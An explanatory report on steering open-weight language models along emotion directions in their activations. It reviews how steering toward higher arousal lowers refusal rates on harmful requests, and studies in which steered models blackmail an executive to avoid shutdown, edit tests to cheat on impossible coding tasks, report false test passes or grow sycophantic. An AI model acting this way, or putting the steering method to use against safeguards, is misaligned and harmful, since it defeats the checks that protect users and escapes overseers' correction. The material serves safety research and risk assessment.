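# Emotion steering of open-weight AI models and the weakening of their safeguards

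## What is emotion steering, and why does it matter for downloadable models?

Emotion steering changes what an AI language model writes or does by altering its internal activity while it runs. Researchers find a pattern in that activity associated with an emotion, such as desperation or calm, and add it to the model's computation or subtract it. They don't retrain the model or change the user's request. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so it matters mostly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of these models are trained to decline dangerous requests. If steering a model toward some emotion weakens that training, anyone with a copy can use steering to make the model refuse less often.

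### Weights, activations and who can reach them

A language model is a very large calculation that predicts text piece by piece. Its weights are the numbers set during training, billions of them in current models, and they are the same for every user and question. Its activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights and the text in front of it, so they change with every word. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of activations for each piece of text. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used Gemma-2-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google with 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each list.

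Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, which yields a "base" model, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. Safety training is part of this second stage. The developer rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, and its weights shift until it refuses them by itself. A refusal comes from the same chain of activations as any other answer, not from a separate list of forbidden topics, so a person who changes the activations partway through can change whether the model refuses without changing any weights.

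Users of a closed model cannot edit its activations directly, because they can only send text to a chatbot or programming interface and receive text back. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who uses it for what, whereas an open-weight model is a file that nobody can recall. Users of a hosted service do influence activations through the text they send. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that putting negative emotional phrases before a request moved the activations toward unpleasant and subdued emotion. But these users cannot pick a direction, set how hard to push, or hold the push constant through a whole answer, all of which someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can do.

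That person can also switch off protections outside the model. Companies often surround a model with filters that inspect requests and answers, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these are trivial to disable for anyone who holds the weights. They also describe how OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm. They note that OpenAI has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

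The same access is also useful for research. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, notes that some research into how models work needs the parameters themselves, which programming interfaces do not give. Outside researchers could hardly study emotion directions without them. The stakes are higher because downloadable models have become so capable. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI institute put the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

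### Finding a direction and adding it

An affect direction is a direction in the activations that stands for an emotion or mood, with no claim that the model feels it. Researchers find one by subtraction. Sun and colleagues started from GoEmotions, a public collection of 211,225 text samples, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. They kept the samples with a single label, fed them to the model and recorded the activations. Then, for each emotion:

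affect direction = average activation on text with the emotion − average activation on neutral text

The averaging matters because any one angry message is also about something, a parking ticket or a football match, and the activations reflect that too. Over many messages the topics should wash out and the anger should remain. This works only as far as the emotional and neutral texts differ in nothing else, and they always differ in something. Hollowell therefore had another model write 205,200 short stories, twelve for every pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics, so that each emotion appeared against the same set of subjects. (The baseline there was the average over all the emotions instead of neutral text. Hollowell used neutral dialogues separately, to strip out patterns that have nothing to do with emotion.)

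The resulting directions do more than detect emotion words. In ordinary documents that contained an emotion's name, activation along that emotion's direction peaked on the name only 6.1% of the time. But Hollowell found that at least 52% of the directions peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own, which is a reason to treat a label like "desperate" as approximate.

A toy case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations were just two numbers long. On three desperate passages the model computes (5, 2), (7, 4) and (6, 3), which average to (6, 3). On three neutral passages it computes (2, 4), (4, 6) and (3, 5), which average to (3, 5). The direction for desperation is the difference:

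(6, 3) − (3, 5) = (3, −2)

Steering adds a multiple of this direction to whatever the model is computing:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the same formula, in symbols, as the basic form of the method. Suppose the model is reading an unrelated request and its activation is (2, 4). With a strength of 0.5, the new activation is (2, 4) + 0.5 × (3, −2) = (3.5, 3), which is closer to the desperate average than before. With a strength of −0.5, it is (0.5, 5), which is further away. With a strength of 10, it is (32, −16), which is far from any activation the model computed on any passage. The remaining layers then receive numbers unlike those they processed in training, and the model usually produces incoherent or off-task text.

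Steering has to be strong enough to change a model's behavior but weak enough to leave the model working, and the range of strengths that does both can be narrow. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies that found that steering is fragile and highly sensitive to strength, and that a fixed setting often does poorly across varied inputs. This makes safety experiments in particular harder to interpret. If a steered model answers a dangerous request with nonsense, a simple count of refusals would record a successful attack because the model did not refuse.

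Steering also differs from fine-tuning, the better-known way to alter a downloaded model, which means training it further. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that steering leaves the parameters unchanged, usually needs less data than fine-tuning, and takes few resources to apply. The effect lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the direction.

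### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe moods by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how activated or calm they are. Excitement is pleasant and activated, relief is pleasant and calm, anger is unpleasant and activated, and sadness is unpleasant and calm. The psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle around these two axes in 1980. The scheme is useful for steering because a direction named after a single emotion mixes valence and arousal. If steering toward anger changes a model's behavior, researchers can't tell from the name alone which of the two caused the change.

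Researchers at Anthropic set off the current work in April 2026, when they reported directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of the evidence, reports that the axis along which those directions differed most matched human ratings of valence with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The next-largest axis matched arousal less closely. Steering along some of the directions also changed the model's behavior. Claude's weights are private, so the implications for downloadable models depend on whether they contain the same structure.

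Small open-weight models appear to represent valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, much as people rate it. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, then read both sets so that the researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the stories. The correlation with human valence ratings reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The correlation for arousal, or how intense an emotion is, was much weaker. It never rose above 0.45, and on the stories Apertus wrote it stayed at about 0.2 or below in both models. Because both models did better on Gemma's stories, van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the weak results are due more to the stories than to the models.

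| Model | Weights | Match with valence | Match with arousal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 0.81 | 0.66 | Anthropic's study |
| Apertus-8B | open | 0.76 | 0.45 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-E4B | open | 0.83 | 0.41 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-27B (base) | open | 0.72 | 0.67 | Hollowell |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The figures for Apertus and Gemma-4 come from whichever layer gave the best result, which makes them look somewhat better, while those for Claude and Gemma-2 come from one layer chosen beforehand. The result for valence looks solid, but the result for arousal looks much less so. Hollowell did not count the 0.67 for arousal as a replication because it held only with the full set of emotions and only in the later part of the network.

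Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also found the two-axis arrangement in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction specific to pain by contrasting painful situations with frightening, infuriating or merely bad ones. They found one in all 25 open-weight models they tried, which ranged from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. It was about as clear in base models as in finished assistants. Together with Hollowell's result, also from a base model, this suggests that models learn affect directions from human writing during the first stage of training. If so, developers probably cannot prevent these directions from forming by changing how they train the assistant.

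A correlation of this kind shows that researchers can read something like valence from a model's activations. Van der Ben and colleagues left for future work whether adding the direction changes the model's output. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving steered models emotionally neutral prompts and having software rate the pleasantness of the answers from 1 to 5. Unsteered answers averaged 3.05. Pushing valence up raised the rating by as much as 0.75, and pushing it down lowered it by as much as 0.73, so the direction controls tone. But those shifts came at maximum strength, and in the same team's tests on refusal, pushing valence down that hard turned most of the output into broken text.

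None of this requires the model to feel anything. Williams accepts that the studies found internal states that affect behavior, but argues that their tests do not distinguish states that work like pleasure or distress from similar possibilities, such as role-play. The Anthropic team found that the model uses the same directions for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. A model steered toward desperation may therefore be doing something closer to writing a desperate character. The behavior still matters to anyone assessing the risk of a release.

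### Two meanings of disinhibition, and who the adversary is

People who worry about emotion steering speak of a "disinhibited" model, and the word covers two kinds of behavior that the experiments measure separately.

One way safeguards can weaken is that the model answers harmful requests it would previously have refused. The standard measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests in a test that the model declines, which Sun and colleagues measured on three public test sets. A falling refusal rate doesn't by itself show that the model is giving more harmful help, because an answer can be evasive, wrong or incoherent without being a refusal. The concern is harmful compliance, a coherent answer that gives the harmful help requested.

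A steered model may also choose harmful actions that nobody asked for. The request is innocent, but the model carries it out in a harmful way. This matters most when the model works as an agent, taking steps on its own with software tools. Tagliabue and colleagues offered steered models a choice of buttons, some of which deleted the user's photos. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, which means cheating to pass a test or earn a score instead of doing the task. They steered with a direction for a task that is going badly, which is closely related to an emotion.

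Evidence about one of these behaviors does not apply to the other. A test made up of dangerous questions cannot detect whether a model deletes a photo album, and a model could keep refusing every question on the test while cheating on programming tasks.

The adversary who matters for open-weight models already has the weights and wants either harmful help or a harmful agent. For example, a member of a terrorist group might want instructions, and a criminal might want an agent that attacks other people's computers. Harm they didn't request is of doubtful value to either of them. The criminal needs an agent that carries out harmful orders competently, and an agent that cheats at its tasks or deletes files at random is a poor tool for that.

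This person works unobserved, has no account for a company to suspend, and can try as many times as they like. Their main limits are hardware and skill. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, but smaller models require much less of both. Besides emotion steering, the same person could mount a fine-tuning attack, which is further training that weakens a model's safeguards, or remove the refusal direction, which is the direction that best separates a model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. Emotion steering makes such a person more dangerous only if it achieves something these methods do not, or achieves the same thing with less effort.

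## Does emotion steering make open-weight models refuse fewer harmful requests?

Emotion steering made the models that Sun and colleagues tested refuse fewer harmful requests, though the size of the effect varied a great deal. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, moderately toward higher arousal, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 59.5%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model from Alibaba, fell from 89.5% to 67% under the strongest steering they tried. But Llama refused more often when they added the direction for a single emotion, whether fear, anger or sadness. These figures count refusals, so they don't measure how often the steered models gave harmful help.

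### Building the two axes

Sun and colleagues started with their 27 emotion directions, then had the model itself rate each emotion word for valence and arousal from −1 to +1. They averaged its ratings over three versions of the question. Llama rated joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, anger −0.67 and 0.87, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.

The next step was to find the directions in the activations that best reproduce those ratings. The team subtracted the average of the 27 emotion directions from each of them and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors differs most. This gives every emotion a short list of coordinates, z₁, z₂ and so on, one per component. For valence, the team then looked for weights b₁, b₂ and so on that bring a weighted sum of the coordinates close to the rating:

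predicted valence = b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₖzₖ

The technique, ridge regression, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty guards against overfitting, which is a danger with only 27 data points. The valence axis is the sum of the component directions, using the same weights. The team built the arousal axis in the same way and made the two axes perpendicular, so that pushing along one does not also push along the other.

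In Llama, the predicted ratings correlated with the model's own at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The two Qwen models came close, at 0.96 and 0.97 for valence and 0.79 and 0.81 for arousal. A regression should reproduce the ratings it was fitted to, so a test on new data is more informative. The team ran 44,728 English words through Llama and compared their positions on the axes with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The team attributes the weak arousal result to the use of single words, which give little information about how activated anyone is. When the team rebuilt the axes from human ratings instead of the model's own, the valence axis barely changed and the fit for arousal improved in all three models.

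Steering's effects on ordinary text are another reason to be cautious about the arousal results. At full strength, steering toward higher arousal raised the measured arousal of Llama's answers by 0.50 on a five-point scale, but steering toward lower arousal reduced it by only 0.16. Steering toward higher valence raised arousal by 0.49, about as much as steering toward higher arousal did.

The public collection the team used also has no emotion label for calm. The five emotions that Llama rated lowest for arousal were sadness, disappointment, relief, remorse and grief, and only sadness and disappointment scored below zero. The low end of this "arousal" axis may therefore reflect sorrow and regret more than calm. Making the axes perpendicular should have removed some of that influence, but it's hard to know how much.

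### Refusals fell as arousal rose

The team measured refusals on three public test sets. HarmBench contains harmful requests, so it is the only set that directly tests whether steering weakens a safeguard. Unsteered Llama refused 86.5% of its requests. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), so refusing them is a mistake. Llama refused 8% of the XSTest requests and 20% of the OKTest requests.

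On HarmBench, the refusal rate moved steadily with arousal. A light push upward took it to 82.5%, a moderate one to 59.5%, and the strongest to about 5%. Pushing arousal down raised it to about 94%. These are the results at the strongest push in each model:

| Model | Refusals, arousal lowered | Refusals, unsteered | Refusals, arousal raised | Broken output, arousal raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
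| Llama-3.1-8B | about 94% | 86.5% | about 5% | 29–71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.0% | 89.5% | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.5% | 89.5% | 67.0% | 0.5% |

The 5% refusal rate is the most dramatic result here but the least useful, because at that strength 29% to 71% of the arousal-steered model's output was incoherent or off-task. If none of those broken answers counted as refusals, roughly a quarter to two-thirds of Llama's answers were coherent and did not refuse. That would still be a large change, but the range is too wide to rely on. Llama's output stayed under 2% broken only up to a strength somewhere between the light and the moderate push, so the drop in refusals without much broken output was somewhere between 4 and 27 points. Up to that strength, steering did little harm to the model's other abilities, with its score on a set of mathematics problems slipping from 39.2% to 37.8%.

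Qwen3-14B gives the best evidence that the effect is real. Its refusal rate fell by 22.5 percentage points while its output stayed coherent, so broken text can't explain the drop. The result is also much less alarming than Llama's, since Qwen3-14B still refused two-thirds of the harmful requests. The Qwen models needed steering about seven times stronger than Llama did, in absolute terms. At the strength that cut Llama's refusal rate to 5%, both Qwen models still refused about 87% of the requests. The team attributes this to differences in the typical size of activations between model families, which seems plausible. Because of this difference, nobody can assume that a result from one model applies to another without testing it.

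Steering valence had less predictable effects. On XSTest, raising valence cut refusals from 8% to 2%, and lowering it increased them to 55%. On HarmBench, lowering valence moderately increased refusals to a peak of 94%, but lowering it as far as possible cut them to 30%. Most of the output at that extreme was broken, so the 30% figure is very weak evidence about whether low valence makes a model more compliant.

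As a control, the team also steered with nine sets of random directions, using pushes of the same size. Three sets lay in the plane of the two axes, three lay perpendicular to it, and three were fully random. The team reports that refusal rates stayed within 2 to 3 points of where they started for all nine, which rules out the simplest objection, that pushing the activations in any direction reduces refusals. But the results inside the plane are puzzling, because any direction there is a blend of valence and arousal, so most of them should have changed refusal rates quite a lot.

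In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) got similar results when they steered Qwen3-8B by a different method, also using HarmBench. They measured "safety risk", the probability of harmful, biased or made-up output. Compared with a neutral setting, it fell by 21.7% when they lowered arousal slightly and by 52.7% when they lowered valence slightly. It fell by 68.3% when they raised dominance, the sense of being in control, partly because the model gave generic statements that it could not answer. These figures are the best of several settings on each axis, so they overstate the typical effect. The team also ran its random control on a logic test, not on HarmBench. Still, both groups found that lower arousal and moderately lower valence make a model more cautious.

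### Adding a single emotion raised refusals

Sun and colleagues also steered Llama with six of their original emotion directions, one at a time. All six raised refusals on HarmBench at every strength they list. At the moderate push, where raising arousal had cut refusals to 59.5%, the rates were:

| Emotion added | Refusal rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
| Fear | 92.5% |
| Excitement | 93.8% |
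| Joy | 95.5% |
| Anger | 97.5% |
| Disgust | 98.0% |
| Sadness | 98.5% |

The result for sadness fits the two axes, since sadness is unpleasant and subdued, and both of those raised refusals. The results for joy and excitement don't fit. Llama's ratings put them among the most pleasant and most activated emotions on the list, so adding them should have lowered refusals on both counts. The team notes that the sign is reversed and attributes the size of the shifts to each emotion mixing valence and arousal, but that doesn't explain why joy and sadness both raised refusals.

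A likely reason, which the team did not test, is that the single-emotion directions contain a part common to all 27 emotions. Each direction runs from neutral text to emotional text, so it includes whatever distinguishes emotional writing in general. The team removed this shared part from the axes when it subtracted the average to build them. To use invented numbers again, let joy be (4, 3) and sadness (4, −3), where the first number is the shared part and the second is what sets the emotions apart. Their average is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), which are opposites. Steering with the original directions, however, adds 4 along the shared part for either emotion. If the shared part raises refusals strongly enough, joy and sadness will both raise them, whatever their valence and arousal.

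Risk assessors therefore can't reliably predict the effect of steering from the name of the emotion alone. A report that somebody "steered a model toward fear" leaves out whether the direction contains the shared part, which could determine whether refusals rise or fall.

### What this implies for removing calm

One worry about emotion steering is that someone could weaken a model's restraint by steering it away from calm. None of these refusal tests steered with a direction for calm, so what follows is inference.

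If calm means low arousal, removing it should raise arousal and reduce refusals, which would support the worry about weakened safeguards. Raising arousal had a large effect on refusals in Llama. If removing calm instead makes the model frightened or angry, the single-emotion results suggest that refusals should rise. Distress is both unpleasant and high in arousal. On HarmBench, unpleasantness raised refusals at moderate steering strength and high arousal lowered them, so the two effects could partly cancel.

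Third, someone might build a direction for calm in the usual way, from the difference between calm and neutral text, and subtract it. All six emotions that Sun and colleagues added raised refusals. If adding calm would also raise them, subtracting it might lower them. But then subtracting joy might work just as well, and calm would have no special role in making the model refuse.

The evidence doesn't settle whether emotion steering makes models refuse more or less often. There is fairly good evidence for a narrower claim, that steering these models upward along one axis built from arousal ratings lowers their refusal rates. Researchers could answer the question about calm with a simple experiment, by subtracting a calm direction, with and without the part it shares with other emotions, and counting harmful answers as well as refusals.

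### Fewer refusals need not mean more harmful help

Sun and colleagues judged answers with WildGuard, a classifier that Rao, Han and colleagues trained in *WildGuard* (2024) to decide separately whether a model refused and whether its answer was harmful. They separated the two because neither label can replace the other. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a model can explain how or decline to discuss violence, and both answers are harmless, though only the second is a refusal. A model can also respond to a dangerous request without refusing and still provide nothing that a terrorist or criminal could use.

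Harm is also harder to judge than refusal. When three people labelled the same answers, their agreement was 0.72 on whether the model had refused and 0.50 on whether the answer was harmful, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. WildGuard did well on both tasks in Rao and colleagues' tests, but they trained and tested it on answers from ordinary models. Steered models write things that ordinary models don't, particularly near the steering strength at which their output breaks down, so WildGuard's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence that it judges steered ones correctly.

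The Qwen3-14B result is less prone to this problem than the others because so little of its output was broken. Its 22.5-point drop is the most that harmful compliance could have risen among requests it used to refuse. The actual increase could be close to that or well below it.

### Refusal words and compliance words

Sun and colleagues propose that steering along an axis built from emotions affects refusals through what they call lexical mediation. Models refuse in stock phrases. In Llama, 77.1% of refusals contained "I can't", and none of the compliant answers did. Compliant answers often opened with "Here" or "Yes". The team proposes that the refusal words sit in the unpleasant, subdued part of the emotional plane and the compliance words in the pleasant part, so steering makes one set more likely and the other less likely.

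The mechanism is easiest to see at the model's final step. The model holds a fixed list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, called the word's output vector, and scores each candidate for the next word by how well the current activations line up with it:

score of a word = activations · output vector

If steering adds an axis to the activations, each word's score changes by the strength of the push times (axis · output vector), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A push toward pleasantness raises the scores of words that lie toward the pleasant end and lowers the scores of words at the other end.

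The first piece of evidence is that refusal words averaged −0.011 on valence and −0.007 on arousal, while compliance words averaged +0.012 on valence and about zero on arousal. These averages broadly fit the account, but the two groups differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, even though arousal was the axis that controlled refusals cleanly. The paper also gives an angle for the difference between the groups that would put it mostly along arousal, which is inconsistent with the averages.

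The team then looked at the first word of each answer. Without steering, refusal words held 89.6% of the probability on HarmBench. The moderate push toward higher arousal cut that to 65.4%, and the refusal rate fell by a similar amount, 27 points. One would expect the two to fall together under almost any explanation, because most of Llama's refusals start with the same few words. Whatever makes the model refuse less will also make those words less likely at the start.

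A more demanding test held the scores of a small set of refusal and compliance words at their unsteered values while the model wrote. If steering works through those words, fixing their scores should block it. In the unsteered model, fixing them cut refusals from 86.5% to 26%, while fixing the scores of random words changed nothing. The team takes this as confirmation that the words are part of what makes up a refusal. But holding an unsteered model's scores at their unsteered values should have had no effect, so the procedure must have disturbed the model in some other way. It also didn't block steering. With the scores fixed, light steering toward lower arousal raised refusals from 26% to 44%. Without fixed scores, the same steering raised them from 86.5% to 90%, though they had little room to rise. The 18-point rise with the scores fixed suggests that steering also works by some other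 route.

Sun and colleagues got a similar result when they disabled the 500 individual units most closely tied to refusal words. Refusals fell by only about 5 points, so whatever produces them is spread widely across the network. They don't claim that this is the only mechanism, and they examined it mainly in Llama. Joy is also a problem for this explanation, since adding a pleasant and activated emotion should have favored "Here" over "I can't".

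The account still matters for risk assessment. If it is even partly right, there is more reason to doubt that steering increases harmful compliance, because steering that mostly changes an answer's opening words could remove the stock refusal phrase without making the model more likely to supply the dangerous content. The refusal direction, which is nearly perpendicular to both emotional axes, had a stronger effect on HarmBench refusals than they did.

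### Emotional wording, which needs no weights

People without access to a model's weights can still add emotional language to a request. Sun and colleagues placed 15 negative phrases about bad news, such as a ruined career or a missing sister, before 750 requests to Llama. Every phrase raised the refusal rate, by up to 30 percentage points from a baseline of 34%.

Llama refused 86.5% of HarmBench requests and 20% or fewer of the rest. If the 750 requests came from the same three test sets, an overall refusal rate of 34% means that at most about a third of them were harmful. Even if a bad-news phrase had made Llama refuse every harmful request, the overall rate would have risen by less than 5 points. At least 25 of the 30 added points must therefore be refusals of harmless requests, so bad news reduced the model's usefulness far more than it improved its safety.

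In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this side effect directly. They gave each of 512 requests, half of them harmless, two openings, one in which the user sounds calm and one in which the user sounds distressed. Raters confirmed that the second sounded much more distressed and did not change what the user was asking for. On the half of the requests they kept for testing, distress raised the share of harmless requests that Qwen3-8B failed to answer from 5.73% to 22.92%. For Llama-3.1-8B the share rose from 18.23% to 21.35%, or three more requests out of 128. They measured harmful compliance separately, and it barely changed. Llama gave no harmful help with either opening, and Qwen gave it once in 128 harmful requests, when the user sounded distressed.

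The same Llama model reacted surprisingly weakly here, given how strongly it reacted to the phrases about bad news. Two differences between the studies might explain this. The phrases in the earlier study tell the model about a misfortune, while these describe the user's own feelings. This study also compares the results with those for an openly calm user instead of a bare request.

Models sometimes neither refuse a distressed user's request nor answer it. When Miao and colleagues put the distress within the request instead of before it, Llama refused only 7 of 124 harmless requests, but in another 34 cases it sympathised with the user without answering the question. Qwen refused 2 and sidestepped 36. Counting only refusals would have made both models look almost always helpful. A falling refusal rate on harmful requests is hard to interpret for the same reason, because a model that doesn't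 refuse may still not answer.

The team then used steering to undo the effect by estimating how distress shifts activations within a small set of features tied to refusal, and subtracting that shift. With the distressed openings, the share of harmless requests left unanswered dropped to 7.29% in both models. Harmful compliance stayed at zero in Llama and rose from 0.52% to 2.08% in Qwen. Another method, tested for comparison, left slightly fewer harmless requests unanswered, but harmful compliance rose much further, to 31.77% in Llama and 18.23% in Qwen.

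Some emotional input can make models less cautious. Miao and colleagues cite an experiment in which stressful text before a request increased harmful compliance. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that the emotion in a speaker's voice changed how often models gave unsafe answers to spoken requests, and that moderate emotion was often riskier than strong emotion. Keeping a model's weights private doesn't remove this weakness.

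## Does steering toward distress make models cheat or choose harmful actions?

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation made it blackmail and cheat more often, and that steering it toward calm made it do both less often. In the blackmail test, Claude worked as a company's email assistant and learned from the emails that the company was about to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that the unsteered model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate under desperation steering as 72%, and reports that the same steering raised reward hacking from 5% to 70%. Reward hacking was measured on programming tasks whose requirements no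 honest program could meet, but whose tests could be passed with a trick. Anthropic ran the blackmail test on an early, unreleased version of Claude, and the released version rarely behaves this way.

The results for open-weight models are more mixed. Steering toward distress roughly doubled one model's cheating on one programming task, and steering along a direction for pain made another family of models choose destructive options that they almost never chose otherwise. In several other tests, steering had little or no effect. An attacker also probably wouldn't want either behavior.

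### Blackmail in open-weight models

At least two projects have repeated the blackmail test on open-weight models from Google. *Gemotions* (2026) used a compressed copy of Gemma-4-31B, with 100 runs in each condition:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Calm added | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| Desperation added | 89% |
| Calm subtracted | 91% |

The order matches Anthropic's result, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The widest gap, between 82% and 91%, has a standard error of

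√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 100) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 points, so the gap is slightly less than two standard errors. It is also the largest of several possible comparisons, which makes chance a better explanation than it would be for a single planned one. The project concludes that the spread demonstrates a causal influence, which is more than these numbers can support, especially as it reports no runs with a random direction. Dejan AI's *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, a write-up of the same experiment, more reasonably calls the effects "modest".

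The 86% starting rate matters more to a risk assessor than the effect of steering, because anyone who downloads this model gets one that blackmails in most runs of this scenario even without steering. The high starting rate also left little room for steering toward desperation to raise it, so the test can't rule out a larger effect in a model with a lower starting rate.

Gemma 3 12B, a smaller and older model, did have a lower blackmail rate without steering. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a single-model case study, it blackmailed in 67% of unsteered runs and 80% of runs steered toward desperation. With only 15 to 20 runs per condition, that is a difference of two or three runs, and a fifth of the outputs steered toward desperation were incoherent. Doubling the steering strength reduced blackmail to zero because only 7% of the output was still coherent. Steering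 toward calm had a much clearer effect, reducing blackmail to 13% with every output coherent. The case study is therefore better evidence that steering toward calm reduces blackmail in this model than that steering toward desperation increases it. However, even the calm result was not compared with steering along a random direction of the same size.

Steering toward pleasant emotions can also make a model behave worse, and an assessor who tested only for distress would miss this. Williams notes that steering Claude toward "loving" increased sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Steering the open-weight models Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B toward a blend of happy, loving and proud similarly made both more likely to endorse delusional claims, bad business ideas and pseudoscience.

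### Cheating when a task is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues ran the most detailed test of cheating, on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They first had each model write short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as merging code or tuning a neglected piano. The work went well in some stories and badly in others, but the models were told never to mention feelings or say outright how things were going. Subtracting the average activation on the good stories from the average on the bad ones gave a direction they call "task badness". No story contained cheating. If some had, steering with the direction might have raised cheating simply because the direction contained the idea of it.

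To check that the direction tracks failure, the team then showed each model a message saying that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. Activation along the direction rose with N, levelling off at about ten failures, but did not rise comparably with M.

It is less clear whether task badness counts as an emotion. In Qwen, the team split this direction into a combination of 53 emotion directions and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The emotional part accounts for 34% of the squared length, and most of the remainder seems to concern the state of the work. The whole direction is most similar to those for desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, and most opposed to those for content, calm and peaceful.

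For the main test, the team used coding tasks from real software projects, altered so that two of the tests contradict each other. No honest program can pass both. The right response is to report the contradiction, and the instructions forbid changing the tests, so a model that edits or deletes one is breaking an explicit rule. Gemma and GPT-OSS also worked on other tasks:

| Model | Task | Cheating, unsteered | Cheating, task badness added |
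|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Impossible coding task | 41% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Impossible coding task | 42% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Business assignments | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Solvable coding problem | 18.7% | 16.5% |

The increase in Qwen's cheating is large, and broken output doesn't explain it. Half the steering strength was enough to raise cheating to 75%, and at full strength the model still wrote coherently and kept its general abilities. Steering toward desperation raised cheating nearly as much, to 83%. But the increase comes from a single coding task. On the team's other impossible task for Qwen, the unsteered model already cheated 97% of the time, so that task could only test whether subtracting the direction lowers cheating, which it does.

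Steering seems to have affected how long Qwen kept trying. The steered model pointed out the contradiction between the tests as often as the unsteered model, but it gave up on honest fixes sooner and edited the test. This bears on an argument about Claude by Jhaveri and colleagues. If a model blackmails or cheats only because of its goals and its understanding of the situation, they argue, steering toward desperation should make no difference, since it changes neither. Their assumption that steering doesn't change the model's understanding looks about right for Qwen at moderate strength. It fails at higher strengths, at least when the steering vector is subtracted, where Qwen reported that tests had passed immediately after reading that they had failed.

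Gemma's rise from 42% to 56% is much weaker evidence. With 44 to 60 episodes per condition, the 14-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points. But cheating fell steadily when the team subtracted the direction, so task badness probably does affect Gemma, though the size of the increase is very uncertain.

In the business assignments, Gemma played a contractor whose reports a reviewer never accepted, and opening a competitor's report and copying it counted as cheating. Cheating rose from 35% to 43% with steering, which could easily be chance, and it reached 44% with a random direction. The team suggests that task badness drives only intentional cheating. The cheating here may not have been intentional, because the instructions never clearly forbade opening the competitor's file and Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it treated doing so as wrong. This explanation is plausible,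 but the team proposed it after seeing the result. Running the same assignments with an explicit ban would test it.

GPT-OSS could call a function that returned the correct answer, but it was instructed to solve the problem itself. The team thinks steering didn't increase cheating because all of this model's failing runs were already high on the direction, whether or not they ended in cheating, which left little to add. They also steered GPT-OSS less strongly than Qwen, relative to the size of its activations. Stronger steering might not have produced an increase either, because on a separate test of following instructions, steering had already raised the number of prompts on which GPT-OSS ran out of space before answering from 84 to 147 out of 541.

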